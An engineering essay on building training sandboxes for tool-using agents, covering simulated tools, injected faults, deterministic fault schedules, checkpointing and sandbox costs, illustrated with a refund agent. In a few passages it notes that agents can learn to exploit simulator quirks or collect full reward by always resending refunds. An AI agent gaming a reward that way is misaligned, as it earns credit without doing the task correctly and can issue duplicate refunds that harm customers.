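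The list of stored answers can become out of date once an action changes something. For example, if an agent's refund request times out and the agent checks whether it went through, the list can return an empty set of refunds stored before any refund was made. A cache has the same problem if its key leaves out earlier calls. The answers are consistent with one another, but they mislead agents that are careful enough to check.

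### How well simulators track state

A simulator must work out what each call changes, as well as remember the conversation. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 400 tool calls from 167 coded environments. For each call, a model received the complete state of the service and the tool's code, and had to predict the response and list every change to the state. The team ran the code to get the correct answers.

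All seven models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got the state right at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy was 36% to 72% for calls that made one change and at most 4% for calls that made five. It was somewhat higher for calls that made seven or more, because many of these repeat one simple change across several records.

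These figures probably understate how well simulators work in training. A prediction counted as correct only if every field matched, including timestamps that the code reads from the clock and no model could know. The main comparison also ran the models without extended reasoning, and stronger models have since come out. But the test made the task easier by giving the models the state and the code. Simia has neither a stored state nor the tool's code, and engineers who have the code could simply run it.

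The models predicted responses correctly much more often than states. For four of them, when a call made three or more changes and the predicted state was wrong, the response was still exactly right 50% to 64% of the time. In the refund task, the service might have to save the refund, raise the refunded total, update the order, add a note to the support ticket and record the time. A simulator could correctly report that the refund succeeded and later describe the order as fully paid. A mock service can deliberately produce the same contradiction with its HALF_DONE fault, but in that case the trainers know about it and have it in the log.

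Training a simulator for the job helps a little. A 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained to predict the state was right in 45.3% of cases, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven larger models. Its accuracy, like theirs, was close to zero for most calls with five or more changes.

### Requesting a fault

Simulators of this kind return errors mainly when the agent makes a mistake. GTM learned four kinds of error, all caused by bad arguments: a wrong type, a missing parameter, an extra parameter or an unsuitable value. The prompts for Simia and for the simulator of Tang and colleagues likewise specify an error when a call is invalid, and neither specifies outages or timeouts. By default, a simulated service therefore produces about as few service faults as a coded one.

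Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents, has an experimental simulator that lets engineers add faults by rule. Google intends it for testing agents, but the design would also suit training. According to ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations*, the simulator intercepts each tool call. If engineers haven't configured the tool, it runs as normal. Otherwise, the simulator checks a list of fixed injections in order, and if none applies, a language model can write the response.

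For the refund tool, the rules might look like this in simplified form:

```
tool: refund
  1. if charge is "lamp-order":
         wait 30 seconds
         return error 504, "Gateway timeout"
  2. with probability 0.1, seed 7:
         return error 503, "Service unavailable"
  otherwise:
         let the model write the response
```

The first rule affects only the broken lamp, and the second affects about one in ten of the other refund requests. An injection can also return a fixed response, such as a wrong price in an order lookup. No setting controls how long a fault lasts. A rule with probability 1 affects every call it matches, and a lower probability gives each call a separate chance to fail, so making only the first two calls fail would need extra code.

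Unconfigured tools run as normal, so the name in the rules must match the tool's registered name exactly. A misspelling could send refund requests to the real payments service.

### A timeout with no cause

When the first rule applies, the agent gets a timeout after thirty seconds and the refund tool never runs, either for real or in simulation, so nothing has determined whether the refund exists. The agent then sensibly asks for the list of refunds, and the language model has to generate that list.

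ADK keeps a store of the items created during a session and returns a "not found" error when the agent asks for one that was never created. If a refund request times out, the refund would presumably be missing from the store, so a query for it would likely return an empty list. Every timeout would then mean a lost request, and an agent could earn the full reward by always resending the refund. Simia bases its responses only on the conversation. It might list the refund because the agent requested it, or omit it because the request returned an error, so two agents that behaved identically could get opposite answers.

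Tang and colleagues already give their simulator the user's underlying goal, which the agent can't see. Engineers could likewise state in the simulator's prompt that the first refund went through and its reply was lost. The simulator would then have to keep the refund list, the order and the account balance consistent with that refund, which is the kind of bookkeeping that EnvSimBench found unreliable. As with a recording, the verifier would also have no database in which to count refunds.

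### Where the saving is worth it

A simulator takes almost no work to set up for a new service, since a tool definition and perhaps an example are enough. But each tool call then requires a call to the simulator's language model. A batch of 2,048 rollouts with ten tool calls each requires about 20,000 such model calls per training step. Tang and colleagues used four of their eight GPUs to run the simulator.

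They also argue that a simulator doesn't have to be accurate. An agent that asks for the weather in Seattle can learn to choose the right tool, pass the right city and read the result correctly even if the simulated weather is wrong. Their results support this for ordinary tool use. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 39.9 to 46.4 on the multi-turn part of BFCL after training in environments simulated by a copy of the same model.

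The argument fails for the refund, because the agent's right action depends on whether the money has moved. An agent can still learn the right behavior from a false weather report, but with a false list of refunds, training rewards the wrong decision. An agent may also learn to rely on quirks of the simulator, such as unusually helpful error messages.

The refund agent's tools could reasonably be split between a language model and a small mock service. The language model could simulate product searches and answers to shipping questions, where a plausible response is good enough. The mock service would handle orders and payments, and record whether each refund exists before the agent sees a timeout. If engineers want more varied wording, a language model could also write the error messages, as long as the mock service's code determines the outcome.

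## Determinism: what can be reproduced and what needs to be

A deterministic sandbox is the obvious remedy for a simulator's inconsistent answers. Engineers use "deterministic" to describe several properties, some much harder to achieve than others.

### Three meanings of "deterministic"

A fault schedule is deterministic if the same seed and the same agent actions always produce the same faults. A service is deterministic if the same history of calls and faults always leads to the same response. Caches such as TVCACHE depend on this property. A rollout is deterministic if the whole attempt repeats exactly, including every word the model writes.

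MCP-Injector's schedule is deterministic because it draws its decisions from a random number generator with a fixed seed. But Iannillo and colleagues point out that whole runs don't repeat exactly, since the software that runs the model and the model that judges the results both vary.

Turning off the random sampling of the model's words doesn't make rollouts identical either. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested untrained coding agents three times each, with the model always choosing its most likely next word. Scores still varied, with a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points. The paper attributes this to both the model's serving software and the sandboxes. Serving software processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, which can change how the results are rounded. If two words are almost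 equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. This can lead to a different tool call, and the rest of the rollout may then differ too.

Training doesn't need identical rollouts, and a group of identical rollouts would provide no signal. Exact repetition is useful for testing the software around the model, and engineers can get it by removing the model. Xu replaced the model with recorded responses. Huang and colleagues used a prerecorded sequence of tool calls to compare two ways of loading files into DeepSeek's sandboxes, so the runs differed only in how the files were loaded.

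### How one extra call shifts the faults

Two agents can face very different faults even under the same seeded schedule. Suppose the injector takes the next number from a single random stream at every tool call and injects a fault if the number is below 0.2. For one seed, the stream begins 0.61, 0.12, 0.83, 0.47. Two agents handle the broken lamp case, and the second checks for existing refunds before it issues one.

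| Random number | First agent's call | Second agent's call |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | Find order | Find order |
| 0.12 (fault) | Refund $40 | List refunds |
| 0.83 | List refunds | Refund $40 |
| 0.47 | Send email | Send email |

The first agent has to work out whether its refund went through, while the second just has to repeat a lookup. If only the first agent makes a mistake, training will favor the early lookup, even though the lookup did nothing but move the fault to a call that is easier to recover from.

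Engineers can avoid this by computing each random number from a key that identifies the call:

```
draw(seed, task, tool, n):
    text = join(seed, task, tool, n)
    return sha256(text), scaled to between 0 and 1

before each call:
    n = 1 + earlier calls to this tool in this rollout
    if draw(seed, task, tool, n) < fault_rate[tool]:
        inject the fault
```

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a number that looks random but never changes for that text. The first refund call now gets the same number in every rollout, no matter how many lookups come before it.

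Python's built-in hash function can't replace SHA-256 in this scheme because, by default, it gives different results for the same text in different processes. If the agent makes two calls to one tool at once, the injector should number them in the order the model wrote them, because their order of arrival may vary. A retry has a new call number and therefore a new draw, so a lasting fault needs a stored duration, such as "the next three calls". Engineers should add the training step to the key. Otherwise, the same task will fail at the same point every time it comes up, and the agent may memorize where.

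Agents with the same schedule can still encounter different numbers of faults. In tests of MCP-Injector, runs averaged 8.6 faults with one agent framework but only 2.3 and 1.8 with the other two. Of the 450 runs meant to contain faults, 55 had none. In 29 of these, the agent never called a tool, and in the other 26, the injector picked an intermittent fault that never occurred.

### Should a whole group meet the same fault?

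With keyed draws, trainers can choose whether the rollouts in a group share their faults. Leaving the rollout's number out of the key gives all eight refund attempts the same fault schedule, while including it gives each attempt its own.

The choice affects how much of the difference between two rewards comes from luck. For two rewards X and Y,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

Suppose the refund agent succeeds 75% of the time without a timeout and 25% of the time with one, and half of all rollouts have the timeout. Each reward then has a variance of 0.25. If the injector samples the timeout separately for each rollout, the covariance between two rollouts' rewards is zero and their difference has a variance of 0.5. If it samples once for both rollouts, the covariance is 0.0625 and the variance of the difference falls to 0.375. A quarter of the variance under separate sampling came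 from the injector rather than the agent's behavior.

Scoring clean and faulty rollouts separately, as Chen and colleagues do, also removes this luck, but it leaves fewer rollouts to compare in each group. If four of the eight rollouts have the timeout and each of those succeeds 25% of the time, all four have a 32% chance of earning the same reward and providing no signal. If all eight have the timeout, the chance is 10%.

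It therefore seems better by default to give every attempt in a group the same fault and leave other groups without faults. This works badly for very hard faults, because all eight attempts will usually fail.

The cause of the timeout can also be the same within a group, but it has to vary between groups. The table shows the advantages (reward minus the group's mean) if rollouts are split equally among three habits after a timeout.

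| Habit after a timeout | Reply lost | Request lost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the refunds, then decide | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Always resend | −0.67 | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| Never resend | +0.33 | −0.67 | −0.17 |

Checking does best only when averaged over both kinds of group, and the proportion of each kind also matters. If 80% of groups had lost replies, never resending would still average +0.13, so early in training the agent would learn to skip resending more often.

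### What varies inside a sandbox

A sandbox has many small sources of variation besides the injected faults. The following table lists some of them, most of which Li and colleagues found in coding tasks. The remedies for the network and for package versions are also theirs, and the other remedies are ordinary engineering practice.

| Source | What can go wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | A test depends on the time zone, or an order passes its refund deadline during training | Start every sandbox at the same simulated time |
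| Network | An outside website changes or doesn't answer | Replay recorded responses |
| Package versions | An install command fetches a newer release | Install from a frozen copy of the package index |
| File order | A program processes the files in a folder in a different order | Sort the list first |
| Random numbers | A program shuffles its data or stores a set in a different order | Fix the seeds, including the one for hashing |
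| Thread timing | Two requests arrive together, and either may go first | Process calls one at a time, in a fixed order |

A simulated clock still has to move, or nothing would time out. Advancing it by a set amount with each call keeps it reproducible. Thread timing is harder to control because forcing a program to run one thread at a time can slow it down and hide real bugs. For a small mock payments service, though, handling one call at a time has little downside.

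Some of this variation, such as different customers, dates and package versions across tasks, makes the agent more adaptable. Trainers mainly need to remove differences between rollouts of the same task.

### Counterfactual Rollout Replay

Counterfactual Rollout Replay depends on a reproducible sandbox. After a coding agent finishes a task, the software selects up to four steps where the model was uncertain, with a preference for those that change files. For each one, it restores the sandbox to that moment, has the model choose a different action, and lets it continue to the end. The original action's advantage is then

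A = R(original) − R(alternative)

where R is the final reward. For the refund agent, the software could return to the moment after the timeout. If the agent originally checked the refunds and earned 1, and the alternative attempt resent the request and earned 0, the check would get an advantage of +1. The ordinary group method can't single out one step in this way.

Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, without injected faults. It solved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A model trained with the ordinary group method, given the same hardware and time, solved 36.7%.

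If a test passes or fails at random, the method may credit the agent's action for a result that was due to chance. The team filtered the tasks before training to prevent this. They ran each task's known correct solution three times in separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and test orders, and kept the task only if every test gave the same result each time. This removed 166 tasks (6.8%) from one collection and 9.4% of the tasks from another, leaving 3,472. Most of the 166 had tests that depended on the order of items in a set, on randomized hashing or on the time zone.

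The team set up a package mirror that fixes every package version when a task enters the collection. For the few tasks that make web requests, the software recorded the requests and responses while running the correct solution, then replayed them in training. The team excluded tasks whose later requests didn't match the recording.

Three reruns can miss many flaky tests. A test that fails randomly 5% of the time has an 86% chance of giving the same result all three times, and it would take 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. The filter also runs only the correct solution, whereas an agent may write code that behaves unpredictably in ways the solution doesn't. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some variation remained, mainly from file order.

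They also tested the effect of this noise by replacing some outputs in replayed steps with outputs from other reruns. In shorter training runs, the score fell from 36.2% without added noise to 35.6% with 5% of outputs replaced and 34.8% with 10%. The ordinary method scored 33.4%. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the method still seems to work with a little noise.

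Slow restoration lowered the score more. The score fell to 34.8% when saving, restoring and replaying took twice as long, and to 33.2% when they took four times as long, which was no better than the ordinary method.

### DeepSeek's command log

DeepSeek had to restore rollouts because its scheduler routinely interrupts training jobs to make better use of the GPUs. In earlier versions of the system, the agent loop (the program that passes messages between the model and its tools) ran inside the GPU job. An interruption destroyed the loop but left the sandbox running, so the training software might resume from an earlier point in the rollout than the sandbox had reached.

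DeepSeek solved this by logging commands and their results. When the job resumed, the software gave the agent loop the logged result of each completed command instead of running the command again, which avoided repeating actions such as refunds.

A log of this kind can miss an action that has already happened. If the job is interrupted after the payments service issues the refund but before the software records the result, the resumed job, like an agent whose reply was lost, cannot tell whether the refund was issued.

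From DeepSeek-V4.1 on, the agent loop runs outside the GPU job. One container holds the agent's software and tools, and another manages the rollout. Together they keep the loop's complete state, so a resumed GPU job reconnects and continues. According to Huang and colleagues, this removes the recovery code from the training software and makes failures simpler to handle.

While the job is suspended, its sandboxes sit idle but still take up memory, so the training software pauses them. For a container, the platform freezes the processes and moves their memory to disk. For a small virtual machine, it saves a snapshot and shuts the machine down. The next request wakes the sandbox automatically. Huang and colleagues didn't measure this part of the system, so it is unclear how much time the new design saves.

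Pausing jobs is another reason to measure a fault's length in tool calls rather than real time. A forty-second outage would end while the job was paused, and the agent would miss it.

### Checkpoint and fork with DeltaBox

A checkpoint saves the complete state of a sandbox, and a fork starts one or more copies from it. The state includes files and the memory of running programs, and the two have to match. Suppose a mock payments service stores refunds in a file but keeps the account balance in memory. If the software restores only the file after a $40 refund, the refund record disappears but the balance stays $40 lower.

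Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, made this fast by saving only what has changed. In their coding tasks, one step changed about 12% of the program's memory on average and 0.005% of its files. A checkpoint works as follows:

1. The agent finishes an action and waits for the model's next reply.
2. DeltaBox makes the current layer of files read-only and puts an empty layer on top. Later changes go into the new layer, so the old files stay intact.
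3. It copies the running program and freezes the copy as a template. The two share memory until one of them changes something.
4. In the background, it also saves the program to disk in case it later has to delete the template to free memory.

DeltaBox rolls back by switching to the old file layers and starting a new copy of the template. It forks by starting several copies and giving each its own layer for changes.

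DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, all of it while the agent was waiting for the model. Restoring took 1.86 milliseconds from a template and 9.29 from disk. DeltaBox could start up to 64 copies at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. E2B and CubeSandbox, which restore whole virtual machines, took 0.42 and 0.64 seconds to restore a sandbox. A method that copied the files and repeated the agent's earlier actions took 14.2 seconds. About 45% of that time was spent restarting the agent's software and loading its indexes, so a small payments service would probably restart much faster.

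The difference leaves GPUs idle for longer when they have to wait for new sandboxes. The team calculated that GPUs would be busy for 95% to 97% of a training step with DeltaBox, compared with 66% to 67% with E2B and 47% to 57% with CubeSandbox. These figures assume that training stops while the sandboxes start. Many systems prepare the next rollouts while training continues, so they would gain less from DeltaBox.

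For a refund group, DeltaBox could start eight copies right after a lost reply, without replaying the earlier calls in each one.

The checkpoint must also include the fault injector's state. If a proxy outside the sandbox counts the tool calls, restoring the sandbox leaves the count too high, and the agent gets the wrong faults. If the injector is inside the sandbox and uses an ordinary random stream, all eight copies start at the same position in it, but the first extra call in one copy will shift that copy's later faults. Keyed draws avoid this as long as the checkpoint includes the call counts.

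DeltaBox can't undo anything outside the sandbox. It can restart a download but not reverse a refund on a live payments service. Dong and colleagues note that undoing actions like the refund needs help from the service, such as a way to cancel them. DeltaBox's copies share one operating system kernel and any files outside the task folder, so engineers need to keep the payments service's data inside that folder.

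### The argument for deterministic environments

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, go beyond using determinism to make faults repeatable and argue that companies should redesign real services so that agents encounter fewer failures. They limit the argument to tasks whose results someone can verify, for instance through a payment or a delivery.

They call an environment deterministic if it gives stable answers, ranks results faithfully, lets agents verify what it reports, and responds within a stated time. They then define δ as the probability that its response at one step is correct. The argument has four premises:

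1. Each step of a task succeeds with probability δ.
2. The steps succeed or fail independently.
3. The agent doesn't retry.
4. Recovering from a failed step takes time.

A task with k steps therefore succeeds with probability at most δᵏ. If δ is 0.9, an agent completes a six-step task at most 53% of the time and a ten-step one at most 35%. Ding and Wang conclude that improving the environment brings exponential returns, while making the model more robust brings linear returns at best.

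In this argument, "deterministic" means correct rather than repeatable. Ding and Wang point out that a service that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent but has a δ of zero. A fault-injecting sandbox can likewise repeat its faults exactly and still have a δ of only 0.8.

The arithmetic is right, but the second and third premises are often false. Outages tend to cluster, so failures are rarely independent. Suppose half of all sessions are perfect and the other half have a δ of 0.8. The average δ is still 0.9, but a six-step task now succeeds 63% of the time instead of 53%. Ding and Wang discuss this case and accept that clustering can raise the success rate.

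Retries make a larger difference. With r attempts at each step, their formula for the chance of success becomes

[1 − (1 − δ)ʳ]ᵏ

If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability δ = 0.9, allowing two attempts per step raises the success rate on a six-step task from 53% to 94%. Ding and Wang reply that agents can make only a few retries and that success still falls exponentially as tasks get longer. That is true, but the fall is slow when two attempts bring the success rate per step to 99%. The formula is too optimistic for faults that persist or give no error message, and for actions like refunds, where a careless retry does harm.

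Robustness brings more than linear returns because its gains compound across steps. If an agent recovers from half of all failures, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, just as it would if the service improved by the same amount. In both cases, the success rate over six steps rises to 74%.

The objection Ding and Wang take most seriously is that better training will teach agents to cope with the noise. They answer that better training and better environments complement each other, and they promise to withdraw their position if deployed agents exceed 90% success on tasks of eight or more steps using today's typical business services. They expect less than 50% at a δ of 0.9, even with generous retries, although their own formula gives 92% with two attempts per step.

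They also propose testing the theory directly by replacing 0% to 30% of the tool responses in τ-bench with plausible wrong ones and measuring how quickly success falls. The random seed would depend on the task, the trial and the error rate. Leaving the rate out of the seed and using keyed draws would be better, because every error at the 5% level would then also occur at 10%, making the comparison between levels less noisy.

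For training, the more basic objection is that real services aren't deterministic, and the company that deploys an agent controls few of them. The shop can improve its own orders service, but its agent will still face outages at the payments company and lost network replies.

Ding and Wang also argue that wrong responses waste training data because trainers have to filter them out. This is true of accidental failures but not of planned ones, because trainers can reward the agent for handling those. A training sandbox can therefore break some of their conditions on purpose, by making responses late or inconsistent, but it should usually keep the verification condition.

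## What it costs to run the sandboxes

A sandbox takes up memory and processor capacity from when it starts until the platform removes it, but the agent uses it for only a small part of that time. Injected faults keep it open longer because the agent has to wait for timeouts and take extra steps to recover. The added sandbox time is cheap at 2026 prices, but the GPU time for the model's extra turns and any waiting the faults cause can cost many times more.

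### The infrastructure tax

Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much time the sandbox itself adds to a rollout. They leave out the time the model takes to write its replies and the time needed to compute the reward. What remains is

T = T_create + T_ready + Σ T_action + T_orchestration

T_create is the time to start the sandbox, and T_ready is the further wait until the agent can act. The sum is the time taken by every action in the rollout, including the time to return each result. T_orchestration is the delay added by the software that coordinates the sandboxes. T_create and T_ready occur once per rollout, so they matter most when rollouts are short.

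The team ran the same scripted coding work in single containers, hosted sandboxes, cloud virtual machines, and containers managed by Kubernetes, a system that spreads containers over many machines. For a trivial command, the slowest option took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. For a task that downloads a repository, patches it and runs its tests, the hosted sandbox and the cloud virtual machine differed by a factor of only 1.9. A rollout with 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest option and 42.5 seconds on the slowest. Over a million rollouts, that comes to 6,495 and 11,811 hours of sandbox time, a difference of 5,316 hours.

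All five authors work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, and the hosted sandbox started fastest in their tests. The absolute times also depend on the machines, regions and caches they used. Even if the gap is accurate, it amounts to little money. At about ten cents per hour for one sandbox, a typical price for rented machines, 5,316 hours cost roughly $500. Most of a sandbox's cost comes from the time it spends waiting for the model, which the formula leaves out.

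### Why memory runs out before processors do

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox service at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. In the traced rollouts, a sandbox was waiting for the model's next action for 74% to 91% of its lifetime. Huang and colleagues found similar idleness at DeepSeek, where about 90% of sandboxes use, on average, at most 5% of the processor capacity they request.

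DeepSeek therefore overcommits its processors, promising the same capacity to many sandboxes and relying on few of them needing it at once. One unit of its platform has about 160 machines with 30,000 processor cores and 250 TB of memory. It runs about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, with a peak near 380,000 at once, or roughly 13 per core. If every sandbox lasted 17 minutes, the median for containers, 3 million a day would average 36,000 at a time. The true average is higher because some sandboxes last hours, but the peak is probably still several times the average, since training jobs request sandboxes in bursts. When its own machines are more than 80% full, DeepSeek sends some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines.

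Memory is harder to share, because a sandbox waiting for the model still keeps its running programs and cached files in memory. At the peak, 250 TB of memory is about 0.66 GB per sandbox. MicroVMs, small virtual machines with their own operating system kernels, waste some of this. The host and each microVM may cache the same files separately, and a microVM doesn't automatically release memory it no longer needs. In DeepSeek's tests, keeping one shared copy of the cached files cut peak memory use by 40%, and making microVMs release unused memory cut average use by 21%.

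Amazon's service doesn't overcommit. Each of its coding sandboxes usually reserves two virtual processors (vCPUs) and 8 GB of memory, so one of its machine types has enough processors for 46 sandboxes but only enough memory for 21. In a sample of 198 sandboxes, average memory use was 1.9% of the reservation. Full reservation wastes most of the memory, but it protects rollouts from one another. If too many overcommitted sandboxes need memory at the same moment, the operating system starts killing programs, which adds unplanned failures to the agents' rollouts.

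### Loading the images

Every sandbox starts from an image, a package that contains an operating system, installed software and often the task's own code. DeepSeek's active images totaled more than 130 TB in one week, far more than a single machine can store. Keeping popular images on each machine would help little, because within one job the median container image serves only three sandboxes and the median microVM image serves one. Starting many sandboxes at once therefore causes many downloads, which compete with the sandboxes already running.

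Agents read only 4% to 13% of the data in the images that Huang and colleagues sampled, so DeepSeek loads data only when a program needs it. To test this, the team started 8,192 containers on ten machines. All tasks finished in about 35 minutes, as fast as when the images were already on the machines. With each image downloaded in full, the tasks took more than an hour.

The refund agent needs much less, because every rollout can start from the same image and load its own small database of orders. Engineers should also pass the fault plan to the sandbox as a file, because building a separate image for each combination of task and fault would create a smaller version of DeepSeek's problem.

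### The price of a slot-hour

A slot-hour is one hour of capacity for one running sandbox. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates its price for a training run with 252 sandbox slots that lasted about 70 hours. Eight suitable Amazon machines cost $24.44 an hour at the full on-demand price in September 2026, or $0.097 per slot-hour. At that rate, the whole run would cost $1,709.

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar estimate for 128 smaller sandboxes over 240 hours at April 2026 prices. The total is $3,362 with on-demand machines, compared with $7,078 at Daytona or E2B and $10,305 at Modal. The $3,362 falls to $673 with spot machines, which the cloud provider sells at a discount and can take back at short notice.

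| Provider | Up to 4 vCPUs and 16 GB (Liu and colleagues) | 2 vCPUs and 8 GB (Peng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Own software on spot machines | – | $0.022 |
| Own software on on-demand machines | $0.097 | $0.109 |
| Northflank, Morph | $0.20 | – |
| Prime Intellect | $0.36 | – |
| Daytona, E2B | $0.46 | $0.23 |
| Modal | $0.67 | $0.34 |
| Runloop | $0.84 | – |

The figures in the first column are for different amounts of reserved capacity. The commercial prices are for sandboxes that each have four vCPUs and 16 GB reserved the whole time. The rented machines guarantee each sandbox only a quarter of a vCPU and 0.5 GB, and let it use up to four vCPUs and 16 GB when there is room. If every sandbox needed its maximum at once, the machines could supply about a quarter of the total. An even split would give each sandbox roughly one vCPU and 4 GB, which would cost about $0.12 an hour at Daytona's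 unit prices. Most of the saving therefore comes from sharing capacity, and little from cheaper hardware.

Both estimates leave out the pay of the engineers who run the system. Spot machines have a further cost because a rollout ends early if the provider takes back its machine, unless the team has saved a checkpoint elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues ran their sandboxes on spare processors in the same computer as the GPUs, at almost no extra rental cost, instead of renting the eight machines. In a ten-minute test with more than 200 rollouts, the sandboxes used at most about 50 of the computer's 176 available vCPUs. Sandbox errors ended 0.13% and 0.14% of rollouts in two of the team's training runs but 7.7% in a third, for reasons that aren't clear from the logs. At the higher rate, unplanned failures would make any comparison between clean and faulty rollouts less reliable.

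A refund sandbox could be smaller than any of these. Amazon's service once ran 11,858 sandboxes at the same time, each with a tenth of a vCPU and 128 MB of memory. If its other limits allow, one of the rented machines in the first estimate could hold about 320 sandboxes of that size, at roughly one cent per slot-hour.

Sandboxes also cost little compared with the GPUs used in training. Using list prices, Yan, Wang and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as GPUs in three groups of Amazon's training runs.

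### Starting sandboxes early and suspending idle ones

Platforms can prewarm sandboxes by starting them before anyone requests them. Amazon's trainer grades each finished rollout in a fresh sandbox, and the team compared three pairs of training runs with and without prewarmed grading sandboxes. Prewarming cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. But the runs with prewarming reserved 2.46 times as many vCPU-hours, mostly for sandboxes that sat unused for up to 35 minutes.

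Prewarming had no clear effect on training speed. With prewarming, steps after the first were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 38 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer. In replays of recorded requests, removing unused sandboxes after five minutes instead of 35 roughly halved the idle hours, and a sandbox was still ready for at least 94% of requests. A prewarmed sandbox can serve only tasks that use its image, but this would hardly limit refund training, where all tasks share one image.

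Platforms also have to remove unused sandboxes. If a trainer cancels a request while its sandbox is starting, the sandbox may still start and keep running. In an Amazon stress test, 5,904 sandboxes remained until the final cleanup. The service now tracks each request until it has deleted the sandbox.

Suspending a sandbox whenever the agent isn't using it can cost more than leaving it on. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2026) applied Amazon's prices for small virtual machines to recorded tool calls. Suspending after every call cut the charge for running the machines by 65%, but the fees for saving and restoring snapshots raised the total to 4.9 times the cost of leaving the sandboxes on. With fees like these, suspension suits long interruptions of a training job better than a thirty-second timeout. A team with its own machines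 and a fast checkpoint system such as DeltaBox wouldn't pay them.

### Lighter sandboxes

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs coding tasks without containers. Each rollout gets a private folder, and two Linux features, mount namespaces and chroot, make it look like the whole disk to the programs inside. All sandboxes on a machine share the same Python installations, so each stored environment takes only about 100 MB. For one collection of tasks, storage fell from 295 GB to 13.5 GB. Setup time fell from about 90 seconds to 23, and training results were about the same as with containers.

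These two features separate only files. They don't give each rollout its own network or limit its memory, so eight mock payments services on one machine would need eight different ports, and one runaway program could slow all eight rollouts. The design also requires tasks that work with a standard Python setup. Yuan and colleagues kept only the tasks in that collection that passed their tests after a default installation, and they recommend containers for tasks with strict system requirements.

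*CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shares even more, for agents that use websites and desktop programs. It runs one copy of an application, such as an online shop, for several rollouts and gives each rollout a private "capsule" with its own database changes, files and login session. Each action carries an identifier that directs it to the right capsule. With eight environments running at once on one benchmark, memory per environment fell from 1,745 MB to 190 MB, and the system completed 6.2 times as many environments per second as ordinary containers did. On two other benchmarks, throughput was 2.2 and 3.1 times as high.

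Agents succeeded more often with CUA-Sandbox than with containers in all twelve comparisons, by ten points in one of them. The change should leave the tasks the same, so this suggests that the two setups differed in some way the team didn't intend. Isolation depends on a complete list of everything an application can change. If engineers leave out a cache of recent refunds, for example, one agent may see another's $40 refund and wrongly conclude that its own request went through. The system keeps a private copy of any part it can't safely share, which reduces the saving.

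Sharing a running application also restricts which faults engineers can inject. Freezing the payments service for forty seconds would stop it for every rollout that uses it. A fault hook in the service's code would still work if it checked which capsule each request belongs to. A delayed refund could also arrive after its environment has been reset. To prevent this, CUA-Sandbox waits for open requests to finish before it switches a capsule to a new state, so a long injected delay would also delay the reset.

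### What the faults add

Faults add sandbox time through the proxy that injects them, the waits they cause, and the extra turns an agent needs to recover. The table gives the cost for a million rollouts at $0.097 per slot-hour. It uses Iannillo and colleagues' estimates that a proxy adds 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call and a model turn takes 2 to 15 seconds. It also assumes that the agent needs two extra turns, one to list the refunds and one to resend the request.

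| Source of extra time | Per rollout | Slot-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 10 calls | 1–5 s | 278–1,389 | $27–$135 |
| Proxy, 150 calls | 15–75 s | 4,167–20,833 | $404–$2,021 |
| One 30-second timeout | 30 s | 8,333 | $808 |
| Two extra turns | 4–30 s | 1,111–8,333 | $108–$808 |

In long rollouts, the proxy can take more time than the timeout it injects, and it also slows any clean rollouts that pass through it. The $808 is also high for a realistic fault mix, since it assumes a timeout in every rollout. At the rates that Dong and colleagues use, only about one ten-call rollout in sixteen would have a timeout, and the total would be about $50. A permanent fault can cost much more. If a service never answers and the agent's software waits sixty seconds each time, ten calls take ten minutes.

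Accidental timeouts already take up about 50 seconds of a six-minute rollout in ordinary containers, where Yuan and colleagues counted 0.8 to 0.9 sixty-second timeouts per rollout. With their lighter sandbox, the count was 0.3 to 0.4. They also stopped each agent after 300 seconds. At that limit, three injected thirty-second timeouts would use up almost a third of the agent's time, and a careful agent might fail only because it ran out of time. Trainers should exclude injected waits from any time limit.

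The extra turns cost more in GPU time than in sandbox time. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run that used about 10,500 GPUs for roughly four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts. That is about 4.2 GPU-minutes per rollout, including the GPUs that updated the model. If recovery made the average rollout 5% longer and GPU time rose in proportion, a million rollouts would need about 3,500 more GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $5 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $17,600, more than twenty times the cost of the slots held during timeouts. A refund agent with a smaller model and shorter conversations would need far less GPU time per rollout, though a few extra turns would be a larger share of it.

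Agents that handle a fault badly may take the most turns, for instance by repeatedly retrying after a permanent fault. Limiting the number of turns caps the cost of these retries, and wasted turns should become less common as the agent learns when to stop.

### When GPUs wait for a timeout

While one agent waits, the GPU can generate replies for other rollouts instead of sitting idle, if the trainer schedules the work that way.

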